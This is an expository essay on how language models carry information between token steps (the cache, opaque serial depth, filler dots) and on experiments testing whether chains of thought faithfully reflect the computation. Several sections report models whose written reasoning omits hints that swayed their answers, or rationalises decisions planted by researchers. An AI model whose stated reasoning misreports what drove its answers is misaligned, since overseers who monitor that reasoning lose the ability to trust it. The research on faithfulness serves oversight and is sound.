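Suppose a user asks a language model for 27 × 14, and the model writes 270, then 108, then 378. It appears to have split 14 into 10 and 4, multiplied 27 by each, and added the results. We can trace this the way Hutchins traced the landing speeds. We assume each number is a single token to keep the trace short, although some models write numbers digit by digit.

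| Token step | Text at the start | Work for the pass | Token added |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | 27 × 14 | 27 × 10 | 270 |
| 2 | 27 × 14, 270 | 27 × 4 | 108 |
| 3 | 27 × 14, 270, 108 | 270 + 108 | 378 |

The third column is the simplest explanation of the tokens, but we can't observe it directly. The model could have calculated 378 in the first pass and written 270 and 108 only because worked solutions usually contain such steps. To find out, we would have to change the text or the cache and see whether the answer changes.

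The text also leaves out the plan. At the second step, the model has to treat 270 as 27 times 10 and go on to the remaining 4, but the text doesn't state what 270 stands for. The model can work this out again from "27 × 14, 270", or it can use whatever earlier computation left in the cache. Similarly, the pilots' speed markers showed a boundary on the dial but not the wing setting that went with it.

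### What carries the information

Six things in this system carry information or pass it on. The first is the model's weights, the numbers that training produced.

| Medium | How long it lasts | What can read it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until the developer changes the model | Every forward pass | Training left a gap or an error, which can affect any step |
| Prompt | As long as it stays in the model's input | Every later pass, and people | The user types 72 instead of 27 |
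| Written tokens | As long as they stay in the model's input | Every later pass, and people | A wrong number stays in the text, and later steps use it |
| Cache | Until the software deletes it | Later passes, in which each layer reads only its own entries | The software drops entries to save memory, or rounding alters them slightly |
| Activity within one pass | Until the pass ends, apart from the keys and values that go into the cache | Higher layers in the same pass | The layers run out before the result is ready |
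| Token selector | It keeps nothing | Later passes read only the token it picked | It draws an improbable wrong token |

The selector belongs in the table, although it is a device rather than a store, because every token the model writes goes through it. At the second step, the final probabilities might be 97 per cent for 108 and 1 per cent for 98 (invented figures).

The same wrong number can come from different media, and running the model again may show which one. If the weights lead the model to compute 27 × 4 as 98, it will write 98 nearly every time. If the selector drew 98 even though 108 was more likely, a second run will probably produce 108.

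### How results get from one step to the next

When the model writes 270, the token enters the next pass at the bottom layer, so all the layers can work on it. The cache is more restrictive because each layer's attention reads only the keys and values that the same layer computed for earlier tokens.

In a model with 36 layers, layer 20 might produce the result 270 during the first step. Layer 21 takes layer 20's output as its input, so its keys and values are the first that can contain the result. At the second step, layers 21 to 36 can use the cached result, but layers 1 to 20 can't. If layer 36 produces the result instead, no later layer can compute keys or values from it, so it affects only the probabilities for the next token. If the selector then picks 270, the number goes back in at layer 1. Otherwise, that result is lost.

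Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, draw a language model's computation as a grid, with the layers stacked from bottom to top and the tokens running from left to right. Information inside the model can move up or to the right, but it can return to a lower layer only through a written token.

Each read from the cache happens inside a layer, so it uses up one of the model's 36. A result can pass through the cache to a later token, change something there and move on again at most 36 times, however long the text is. A ship's crew has no such limit, since a plotter who doubts a bearing can ask for it again over the intercom. In the model, the upper layers can send nothing back to the lower ones until a token is output.

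### Why long calculations need the text

A model may well be able to multiply 27 by 14 in one pass, without writing out intermediate results and reading them back. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that circuits can multiply in very few rounds because much of the work can happen in parallel. Writing out intermediate results becomes necessary when a problem has many steps that each depend on the one before.

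One example is repeated squaring, which means squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed divisor, and repeating with the result. Starting from 3 with a divisor of 77, the results are 9, 4 (because 81 = 77 + 4), 16, and 25 (because 256 = 3 × 77 + 25). With a much larger divisor, there seems to be no general way to reach the thousandth result quickly without computing the earlier ones. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports tests on this problem and two others that theorists also believe to be serial. Without a chain of thought, transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, either needed a huge number of layers to solve these problems or could not solve them at all. According to the paper's analysis, the number of layers limits how many computations can follow one another in a single pass, and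 writing *T* intermediate tokens raises that limit to about *T*.

Counting layers is a crude way to measure this, because one layer contains many operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count elementary operations on at most two numbers, and look for the longest series in which each has to wait for the last. Adding four numbers counts as two operations, because we can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums. They call the longest such series between one readable point and the next the model's opaque serial depth. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they calculate an upper bound of

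$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, the logarithm is 17 and the bound is 11,662. For a newer model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives a bound of 21,235 at about 256,000 tokens.

These numbers are large enough that a single pass could contain a good deal of unwritten reasoning, but they are only upper bounds, and the models may do far less. The bound's slow growth matters more for the argument. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to Gemma 3's longest unwritten series, but it doubles the number of passes that written tokens can join.

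### What theorists have proved

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys formal results on which yes-or-no questions about an input of length *n* a transformer can answer if its number of layers stays fixed while *n* grows. The two classes of problem that matter most here are TC⁰ and PTIME. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of simple gates can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input, as long as the number of gates doesn't grow too fast. PTIME contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

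| Length of the chain of thought | Attention assumed | What the model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Softmax or averaging | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Softmax | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Averaging | Exactly the problems in PTIME |
| Unlimited | Softmax | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

Softmax attention, which real models use, gives some weight to every token the model can attend to, while averaging attention gives weight only to the tokens that match best. All four rows assume that the model's numbers gain digits in proportion to log *n* as the input length *n* grows. If the number of digits is fixed, a model without a chain of thought can solve only a smaller class of problems, which doesn't include determining whether most of the bits are ones in inputs of arbitrary length.

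In the second row, a chain that grows only as fast as log *n* leaves the model inside TC⁰, at least under these assumptions, so written working does not always help. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) suggests that many sequential problems may need a number of written steps proportional to the length of the input.

A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, moving one square at a time. To show that a transformer can imitate one, theorists have the model write a record of each move. The model has no copy of the tape, so on each new pass it uses this record to work out the machine's position and the symbol there. Suppose the machine starts at square 0, writes A and moves right, writes B and moves right, then writes C and moves left. The model adds up the moves, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, to find that the machine is now at square 1.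 It then looks for the last time the machine was there, which was the second move, and finds that the machine wrote B.

These proofs support the layer argument, but the gain between the second and third rows depends on the conjecture that PTIME is larger than TC⁰, which nearly all theorists believe but nobody has proved. The results also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't show whether a particular 36-layer model can do a particular sum. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* states that its positive results show only that suitable weights exist, so training may not find them.

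### When the text is not the only way back

The layer constraint comes from the standard transformer's design, and other designs avoid it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss models that feed their final internal state back into the bottom layer instead of choosing a token, which lets them do a long serial calculation without writing anything down. In a recurrent network, which updates an internal state as it moves through the text, the longest series of steps it can do without writing them down grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

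The depth also depends on what we count as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and revises them over up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* puts its bound at 23,571, close to that of Gemma 4, if people can understand the intermediate drafts. If they can't, the depth is up to about 48 times as large. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a version of the measure that developers could determine before training, from the model's design, its training recipe and how they plan to run it.

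Writing one token at a time also slows a model down when parts of a problem could be worked out in parallel. The model in our example writes the results of 27 × 10 and 27 × 4 one after the other, although neither depends on the other. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) calls this the "sequentiality bottleneck" of chain of thought, and gives the example of an arithmetic expression that takes three rounds if independent parts run together and eleven steps if a model writes them out in order. The bearing takers on a ship don't have this problem, because they can sight two landmarks at the same time.

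### How much the cache stores

Compared with a token, a cache entry is enormous. Each attention part contains several units, called heads, that work side by side, and each key or value is a list of numbers whose length is the head dimension. For every token, the cache needs

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

where the 2 counts the key and the value. We can fill in the formula for Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 36 layers and 8 key-value heads. The configuration file that Qwen publishes with the model adds a head dimension of 128 and a number format that takes two bytes. The result is 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token.

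The report gives a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, so specifying one token takes log₂ 151,669, or about 17 bits, which is a little over two bytes. After 8,000 tokens, the text takes up about 17 kilobytes and the cache nearly 1.2 gigabytes.

These figures measure storage, though, and a large file may contain nothing new. A table of the first million square numbers takes up a lot of space, but anyone who can multiply could write it out again. We can rebuild the cache in the same way if we have the weights and the tokens. The tokens determine the first layer's keys and values, that layer's output determines those of the second, and so on to the top, with no random choice anywhere. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write this for each layer as

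$$H(K, V \mid h) = 0$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers that enters the layer for each token, *K* and *V* are the keys and values, and *H* is the remaining uncertainty about them once we know *h*.

They tested the idea by having six small models write 30 tokens with the cache and again without it, always choosing the most probable token. Each model wrote the same text both times. In another test, they replaced old cache entries with a smaller record (5 kilobytes per token instead of 136 for one Gemma model) and recomputed the keys and values when the model needed them. All the tokens matched. With five existing methods that save memory by dropping or shrinking old entries, only 5 to 28 per cent of tokens matched. So the model uses what is in the cache, but the software can recompute it instead of storing it.

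### Rounding

Computers round their numbers, and the order of a calculation can change the rounding. If we keep three digits and add 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, we get 100 after each addition. If we add the two small numbers first, we get 100.8, which rounds to 101. Software often adds numbers in a different order when it uses a cache.

In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three open models on school mathematics problems with and without a cache, using 16-bit numbers. The two texts differed somewhere in every case, even when the models always chose the most probable token. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding differences became tiny and no longer changed any tokens. The 16-bit result seems to contradict Qasim and colleagues, but their proof assumes both versions do the operations in the same order, and their test texts were shorter (30 tokens, against up to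 128).

A small difference matters most when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares runs in two 16-bit formats and describes a partial remedy, which is to use 32-bit numbers to redo only the last multiplication before a token is chosen. This helped with 22 of 100 prompts. In Chodavarapu and Xu's runs, the cached version also got more answers right in eight of nine conditions. They take this as a sign that the rounding differences are systematic, not that caching improves reasoning.

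### What survives between steps

A language model keeps the keys and values of every layer in its cache between steps, so it is wrong to say, as people often do, that everything except the chosen token is wiped. The model does discard some things, including the queries, the top layer's output and the probabilities of the tokens that the selector didn't choose. But if it has worked out, while processing "14", that a 4 will be left over, a later pass may be able to read this from the cache even though the model never wrote it down.

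Each pass therefore has more than the words to work with, although the software could recompute the rest. Levy and colleagues describe a whiteboard, to which we should add the solver's private notes from every earlier visit. If someone threw the notes away, the solver would write the same ones again, because its memory and the words on the board completely determine them.

We can't dismiss the cache as a mere copy of the text just because the text determines it. If the selector always picks the most probable token, the prompt and the weights also determine the whole text, apart from rounding. In that sense, 270, 108 and 378 add no information to 27 × 14. The model may still need these numbers, because deriving them takes computation that it might not be able to finish in one pass.

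### What random selection adds

When the selector draws at random, the text does contain something new, because the weights and the earlier tokens fix the probabilities but not which token is drawn. A draw adds −log₂ *p* bits of information, where *p* is the probability of the chosen token. With the figures above, drawing 108 at 97 per cent adds 0.04 bits, while drawing 98 at 1 per cent adds 6.6. We can rebuild the cache from the text and the weights, but to rebuild the text from the prompt we would also need a record of the draws. Levy and colleagues deal with this by treating the random seed, the number from which the software generates its draws, as part of the input.

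Random selection can help. For Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, Qwen recommends drawing from at most the 20 most probable tokens, with settings that favour the more probable ones. It warns against always taking the most probable token, which can make answers worse or cause endless repetition.

Random selection also lets a model reach the same answer through different chains of steps. One run might add 270 and 108 to get 378, while another might calculate 28 × 14 = 392 and subtract 14. The probability of the answer 378 is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that end in it. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of sum to show that models with a chain of thought can represent the same probability distributions over texts as Turing machines that make random moves. Its proof for transformers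 assumes a simplified form of attention and numbers that gain digits as the text grows.

The selector is a short, ordinary program that can't multiply. But if the model gives similar probabilities to 270 and 392 as a first token, the selector's draw determines which method the later steps follow. We would miss this if we traced only the neural network.

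## Testing what later steps take from the text and from the cache

A model that writes 270, 108 and 378 could store its results in the text, in the cache or in both. Researchers test which of these its later steps use by interfering partway through and checking whether the answer changes. They cut the written reasoning short, put wrong numbers into it or hide a sentence. In some experiments, they leave the text unchanged and replace part of the cache.

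Most of these experiments change the text, which makes their results harder to interpret than they seem. Later passes read earlier words through the cache, so an experimenter who changes 270 to 280 changes both the text and the cache. If the answer also changes, it depended either on the number or on something the model had worked out from it. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to keep the words fixed and change only the cached states.

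### Stopping the model early

The simplest test is to interrupt the model and make it answer with what it has so far. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence that three open models wrote on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They left out the problems that a model could already solve without any written reasoning. After each sentence *i*, they recorded the model's confidence *pᵢ* in the answer it would give at that point, and then looked for the sentence with the largest increase:

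$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

If the confidence after each of four sentences is 0.20, 0.25, 0.90 and 0.92 (invented figures), *i\** is the third sentence. Scalena and colleagues call this sentence the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually became available in one jump. The jump often came long before the end of the reasoning, after 13 to 23 per cent of it in Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B and 43 to 68 per cent in gpt-oss-20b.

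They then took gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems and changed some of the numbers by up to 5 in either direction. The table gives the share of runs in which the model kept its original answer.

| Numbers changed | Before the jump | After the jump |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 per cent | 61 | 95 |
| 50 per cent | 27 | 72 |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later steps are "epiphenomenal", meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. That is too strong, because making half the numbers in those steps wrong changed more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison is also uneven. When they changed the earlier numbers, they deleted everything after the jump, so the model had no later text to use, but when they changed the later numbers, the model could still read its whole correct derivation. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain unless the model was using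 the earlier numbers.

The test goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to an Anthropic model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of thought averaged only about four sentences. The written reasoning changed fewer than 10 per cent of the answers on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 per cent on algebra word problems. Answers could also depend on the text without becoming much more accurate. On logic questions from China's civil service examination, the model relied on its reasoning more than it did on any other set except algebra, yet the reasoning raised its accuracy by only about one percentage point.

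### Which sentences change the outcome

Interrupting a model can make a good plan look useless. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. The right answer is 19, because 6 is 110 in binary and the first digit therefore needs only three. In its thirteenth sentence, the model plans instead to convert the number to decimal. The result, 419,430, lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so it takes 19 binary digits.

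If we stop the model right after the thirteenth sentence, it hasn't done the conversion yet, so the sentence appears to have achieved nothing. Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model carry on. They had it finish the solution 100 times with a given sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, and among the second group they used only the runs in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning. The importance of a sentence is the distance between the two sets of answers:

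$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid \text{different sentence}) \;\|\; p(\text{answer} \mid \text{original sentence})\,\big]$$

This distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the sentence makes no difference. Suppose the model answers 19 in 50 per cent of runs without the original sentence and 90 per cent of runs with it, and answers 20 in the rest. The distance is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits. The model was far more likely to reach 19 with the thirteenth sentence in place.

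"Thought Anchors" studied 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, averaging 144 sentences each. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt influenced the final answer more than sentences that calculated something. When the model had to answer immediately instead, the calculations had the largest effect. Both results make sense, because once the model has written that it will convert a number to decimal, it will probably do the arithmetic however it words that step, but it can't give the result until the arithmetic is done.

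Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the same kind of influence with a simpler quantity, which they borrow from reinforcement learning and call a step's advantage:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

*V* is the probability that the model reaches a particular answer from the text *s*, and *Q* is the probability after it adds the step *a*. Both were estimated by having small Qwen3 models finish the solution 50 times from every step. In one geometry problem, a sentence about a possible error in the problem's set-up had no effect. A similar sentence about a possible error in the coordinates of point A raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent, an advantage of 0.42. Such steps were rare, and fewer of the solutions to easier problems contained one.

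Du and colleagues also found that larger models, and models in "thinking" mode, do better mainly because more of their solutions are likely to succeed from the first step onwards. They describe these problems as "effectively solved before the response begins". For the smallest model, the share of such solutions rose from 24 to 61 per cent with thinking mode.

That doesn't follow from their measurements. *V* is the probability of success if the model continues writing out its reasoning. A navigation crew also has a high chance of success at the start of each fix cycle, but it still needs the chart. A step can therefore have zero advantage and still be necessary. If a model working on 27 × 14 writes 270 in every run, writing it doesn't change the model's chance of success, but the model may be unable to reach 378 without reading that number. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness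 in their own method, which doesn't fully account for results the model could have reached by several routes.

Another experiment by Bogdan and colleagues comes closer to separating the words from the states behind them. They kept the whole text in place but blocked later tokens from attending to one sentence, which made its keys and values unavailable to those tokens at every layer. In the binary example, this showed links between sentences that were far apart. Hiding sentence 32, where the model calculates 419,430, affected sentence 59, where it confirms the number. The results agreed with those from rerunning the solutions in 19 of the 20 cases, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20. Bogdan and colleagues also warn that hiding a sentence makes the model process something unlike anything in its training.

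### Hints that the model uses but doesn't mention

Later steps can also use information that the chain of thought never mentions. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark favouring one option. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

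Young repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Some of the variation may come from the scoring, because in Young's earlier work on the same cases, three ways of deciding whether a model had acknowledged the hint gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

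*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint that a professor favours option B might lead a model to write down reasons for choosing B, and those reasons might in turn lead it to the answer. The text would leave out where the idea came from but still record steps that the model used.

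The hint test shows that a chain of thought can omit something that influenced the answer. It doesn't show that the model relied on a hidden calculation, because the hint stays in the prompt, where every later pass can read it.

### Dots instead of words

Researchers test for hidden calculation by replacing the written reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots. The dots are the same for every problem, so they can't record a result. If adding them improves the model's answers, the model must be passing its results on through the cache.

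Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced chains of thought with filler dots and saw no gain in accuracy. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that the commercial models of the time gained nothing from filler on common tests either, but warns that this might not stay true of larger models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 leading models on three artificial reasoning tasks. Many of them did benefit from filler, by up to 13 percentage points, though the best kind differed between models.

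*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what happens inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the model must add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, 74 + 6 = 80, without writing anything down first. In another, it must work through a chain of equations. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
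|---|---|---:|---:|
| Recall one number and add another | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 |
| Recall two numbers and add them | DeepSeek V3 | 21 | 24 |
| Recall two numbers and add them | Kimi K2 | 27 | 35 |
| Last letter of a name the model has to recall | DeepSeek V3 | 61 | 70 |
| Chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31 | 61 |
| Chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18 | 36 |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question didn't help at all, presumably because the model had no question to process yet.

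When Brauer and colleagues examined the internal states at the dots, they found the numbers the model had to combine. In the atomic-number task, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. Their sum appeared in the upper layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, it had usually recalled both numbers but failed to add them.

Finding a number in the states doesn't prove that the model uses it, so the researchers swapped parts of the cache. They took pairs of problems, such as "Mozart's age at death plus 93" and another person's age at death plus 93, and put the same 100 dots after each question. They then replaced the keys and values at the dots in one problem with those from the other. The text stayed the same, but the other problem's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that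 answer in 13 per cent of cases. With the chain of equations, the swap changed 35 per cent of answers, but only 6 per cent of all answers became the other problem's answer, and the remaining changes were errors caused by the swap.

The low rate of complete swaps is unsurprising, because the model could still read its own question, which contradicted the new states. In the task with two recalled numbers, swapping only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93 per cent of the effect on the ranking. Swapping the other 41 positions produced much less and never made the model give the other answer. So later steps use results that exist only in the cache, although the software could recompute them from the question and the dots.

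But dots don't replace a chain of thought. They give the model more positions to compute in parallel, but the next token is always a dot, so no intermediate result gets back to the bottom layer. In the chain of equations, the values appeared at the dots in the same order across layers as when the model had to answer immediately. When the model could write its working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate results are easy to name, such as a number or a city, and the same method might miss vaguer kinds of preparation.

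### Preparing a rhyme

Models also prepare for later words while they write ordinary text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes a rhyming couplet. The first line is about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and the model ends the second with "rabbit". The second line has to both rhyme and make sense. Anthropic says its researchers had guessed the model would write word by word without much forethought.

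Patterns for possible rhyming words became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these patterns and added the pattern for a different word, the line's ending changed. Making the same change at other positions had no effect. The model had prepared for the ending at the line break, several tokens before writing it, and the text contained no record of this preparation.

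Follow-up studies show that not every model does this. *What's the Plan?* reports that steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's internal states, changes the rhyme in many models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of open models, but when they swapped in states from other runs, only Gemma-3-27B depended on that information. The two results are compatible because steering shows that a model will follow a plan that someone adds, while a swap is a better test of whether it relies on a plan of its own.

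Even less counts as planning under a stricter definition. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* defines a plan as a state that helps cause both a later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. A model meets this definition if representing "accountant" leads it to write "an" instead of "a" and then "accountant". Likewise, having "rabbit" ready at the line break counts only if it also helps cause the model to choose "starving". In couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

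### Planting a decision

If a researcher changes a model's internal state to favour a different decision, the later steps may detect a problem or continue as if the model had made that decision itself. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this with decisions about whether to call an outside tool, such as a search engine. They could often read the decision from the model's states before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed those states towards the opposite decision, behaviour changed in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test.

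In its written reasoning, the model often justified the new decision instead of resisting it. Someone who read only the text would think the model had weighed the options and decided, when the researchers' intervention had changed the decision. This is a serious problem for the view that the decision happens in the text. It doesn't show that written reasoning never affects such decisions, and the very wide range of results suggests that the decision was sometimes hard to change.

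The experiment also leaves open what it means for a model to treat a decision as its own at a later step. A sailor who finds an unfamiliar number in the log may remember that he didn't write it. To do something similar, a language model would need some trace in the cache of what it had been about to write, and would have to compare that trace with the text. A model that merely continues from the existing text would also justify a planted decision, without treating it as its own.

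### Giving the text to another model

A crew can replace its plotter during a watch because the replacement can read the chart. Written reasoning can pass between models in the same way, but the cache can't be passed directly. Its keys and values are useful only to the layers whose weights produced them, and another model may have a different number of layers. Brauer and colleagues could pass cached states from one problem to another because they used the same model for both.

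In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced one sentence of a model's reasoning with a mistaken version written by a differently trained model, then let the first model continue. One problem stated that 30 per cent of an invented people own a television and that 24 per cent of those own at least four. The right answer is 24 per cent of 30 per cent, or 7.2 per cent. The inserted sentence gave 20 instead of 24. The first model used that number and calculated 6 per cent, which wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67 per cent. Such mistakes often changed the answer on the algebra problems but rarely did on easy science questions.

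In another test, a model reworded the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same. The answers therefore depended on what the sentences meant, not on a private code in the choice of words. The test used older models with short chains of thought, so the result may not hold for current ones.

We can also test how much another reader gets from the text alone. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of predicting, partway through the reasoning, what answer DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B would give. One was a probe, a small program trained to predict the answer from the model's internal states. The other was a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the unfinished text and reported whether it pointed to an answer.

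On exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe could predict the answer almost from the start, but Gemini could not until the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, both began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between the probe's and Gemini's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions, while for GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227. On the science questions, therefore, the answer became predictable from DeepSeek-R1's text at nearly the same rate as from its internal states, while the two rates matched less closely for GPT-OSS.

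This is not a full handover, because Boppana and colleagues told Gemini to report the answer in the text and not to work it out. A stronger test would have a second model finish the solution from the same half-written text and would compare its accuracy with that of the first model, which still has its cache. The second model would also have to attempt the problem without the text, since its success might otherwise come from its own ability.

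### Reasoning without choosing tokens

Some researchers have tried to remove the step in which the model chooses a token. In what they call soft thinking, the software keeps all the likely tokens and feeds the next pass a mixture of them:

$$E = \sum_i p_i\, e_i$$

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i*, and *eᵢ* is the list of numbers that normally represents that token at the bottom layer. The aim is for the model to follow several lines of reasoning at once. For 27 × 14, it might start with a mixture of 270 and 392 and pursue both ways of multiplying, whereas an ordinary model has to pick one.

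Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found that this mostly doesn't happen. They ran three models on eight sets of mathematics, science and programming problems. These are the average scores:

| Model | Random draw | Most probable token | Mixture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 71.6 | 72.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 76.9 | 79.2 |

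To see why the mixture did worse than a random draw, they gave QwQ-32B the full mixture, then only its most probable token, and then only the second most probable one. The model's predictions from the mixture were nearly identical to those from the most probable token. When they mixed two tokens with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, traces of both were visible in the first two or three layers, but the token with the higher weight dominated in later layers. A model that received 60 per cent "270" and 40 per cent "392" would probably continue from 270.

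So choosing one token loses less than it seems to, because these models would ignore most of the other options anyway. When Wu and colleagues added randomness to the mixtures, the scores rose above those of ordinary sampling. But their models had learned from ordinary tokens, and might use mixtures better if trained on them.

Other methods train a model to reason in internal states that are fed back in place of words. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines two of them, Coconut and CODI, by interfering with one wordless step at a time. The steps behaved like stages with different roles rather than uniform extra layers, and a step could influence others that weren't next to it. The model's output also favoured an answer well before its internal states had settled on one. Later steps can therefore depend on earlier ones in much the same way without any text between them, although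 people can't read those steps.

### Which tasks need the text

Written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and logic. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* combines results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 sets of problems. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, models did almost as well without a chain of thought as with one, unless the question or reply contained an equals sign. This fits what Lanham and colleagues saw with algebra and school science, and Boppana and colleagues with recall and harder questions.

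The boundary also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that larger models could settle on an answer earlier, and Scalena and colleagues found that model family mattered more than task difficulty. The boundary also moves over time, so a calculation that needed the text two years ago may not need it now. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 can solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes without writing anything down, and that this length has been doubling every nine months. The figure is rough because the human times are also estimates by Opus 4.5.

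When a model does a long calculation in which each result depends on the one before, it works from the text, and wrong numbers there lead to wrong answers. The text is at best a partial report of how the model recalled a fact, found a rhyme or decided early to use a tool. A single chain of thought can contain both kinds of text, with a real calculation in the first half and a long confirmation of an already settled answer in the second.

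Reading the text more carefully won't always show what later steps take from it and what they take from the cache. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the steps that had changed the outcome, and even the best model did much worse than the measurements would have allowed. Special training helped the models much more with solutions that ended in a wrong answer than with those that ended in a right one.

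## Comparing how crews and language models catch mistakes

The experiments with edited chains showed that a wrong number early in a chain of thought often leads to a wrong answer. On a ship's bridge, somebody usually notices a wrong bearing before it leads to a wrong position. Error correction is therefore a good test of the comparison with crews. If token steps resemble a crew, the model should correct some of its earlier mistakes in later steps, and for similar reasons.

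### How a navigation team catches errors

The teams that Seifert and Hutchins watched made surprisingly many mistakes, but they found and corrected virtually all of them themselves, so the finished positions gave little sign of how many there had been. The paper gives no counts, so "virtually all" is a judgement based on close observation, not a measured rate.

They name four things that affect whether someone catches an error. The person needs access to the mistake or some sign of it, and knowledge of the task or an expectation about the result. The person also has to be paying attention, which is harder when the work is heavy and errors are more common. Perspective matters too, because people who use the same number for different purposes notice different things wrong with it.

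Bearing takers often miss their own mistakes because they lack perspective. They treat the job as reading a meter, and pass on numbers they would recognize as wrong if they thought of them as directions. If a lighthouse lies due east and the bearing taker reports 190 instead of 090, only one digit is wrong, but when the plotter draws the bearing on the chart, the line runs nowhere near the ship. Seifert and Hutchins suggest showing bearing takers the full circle of 360 degrees instead of part of the scale, to remind them that the number is a direction. But they warn that someone who knows which reading is plausible may see it on the scale when it isn't there.

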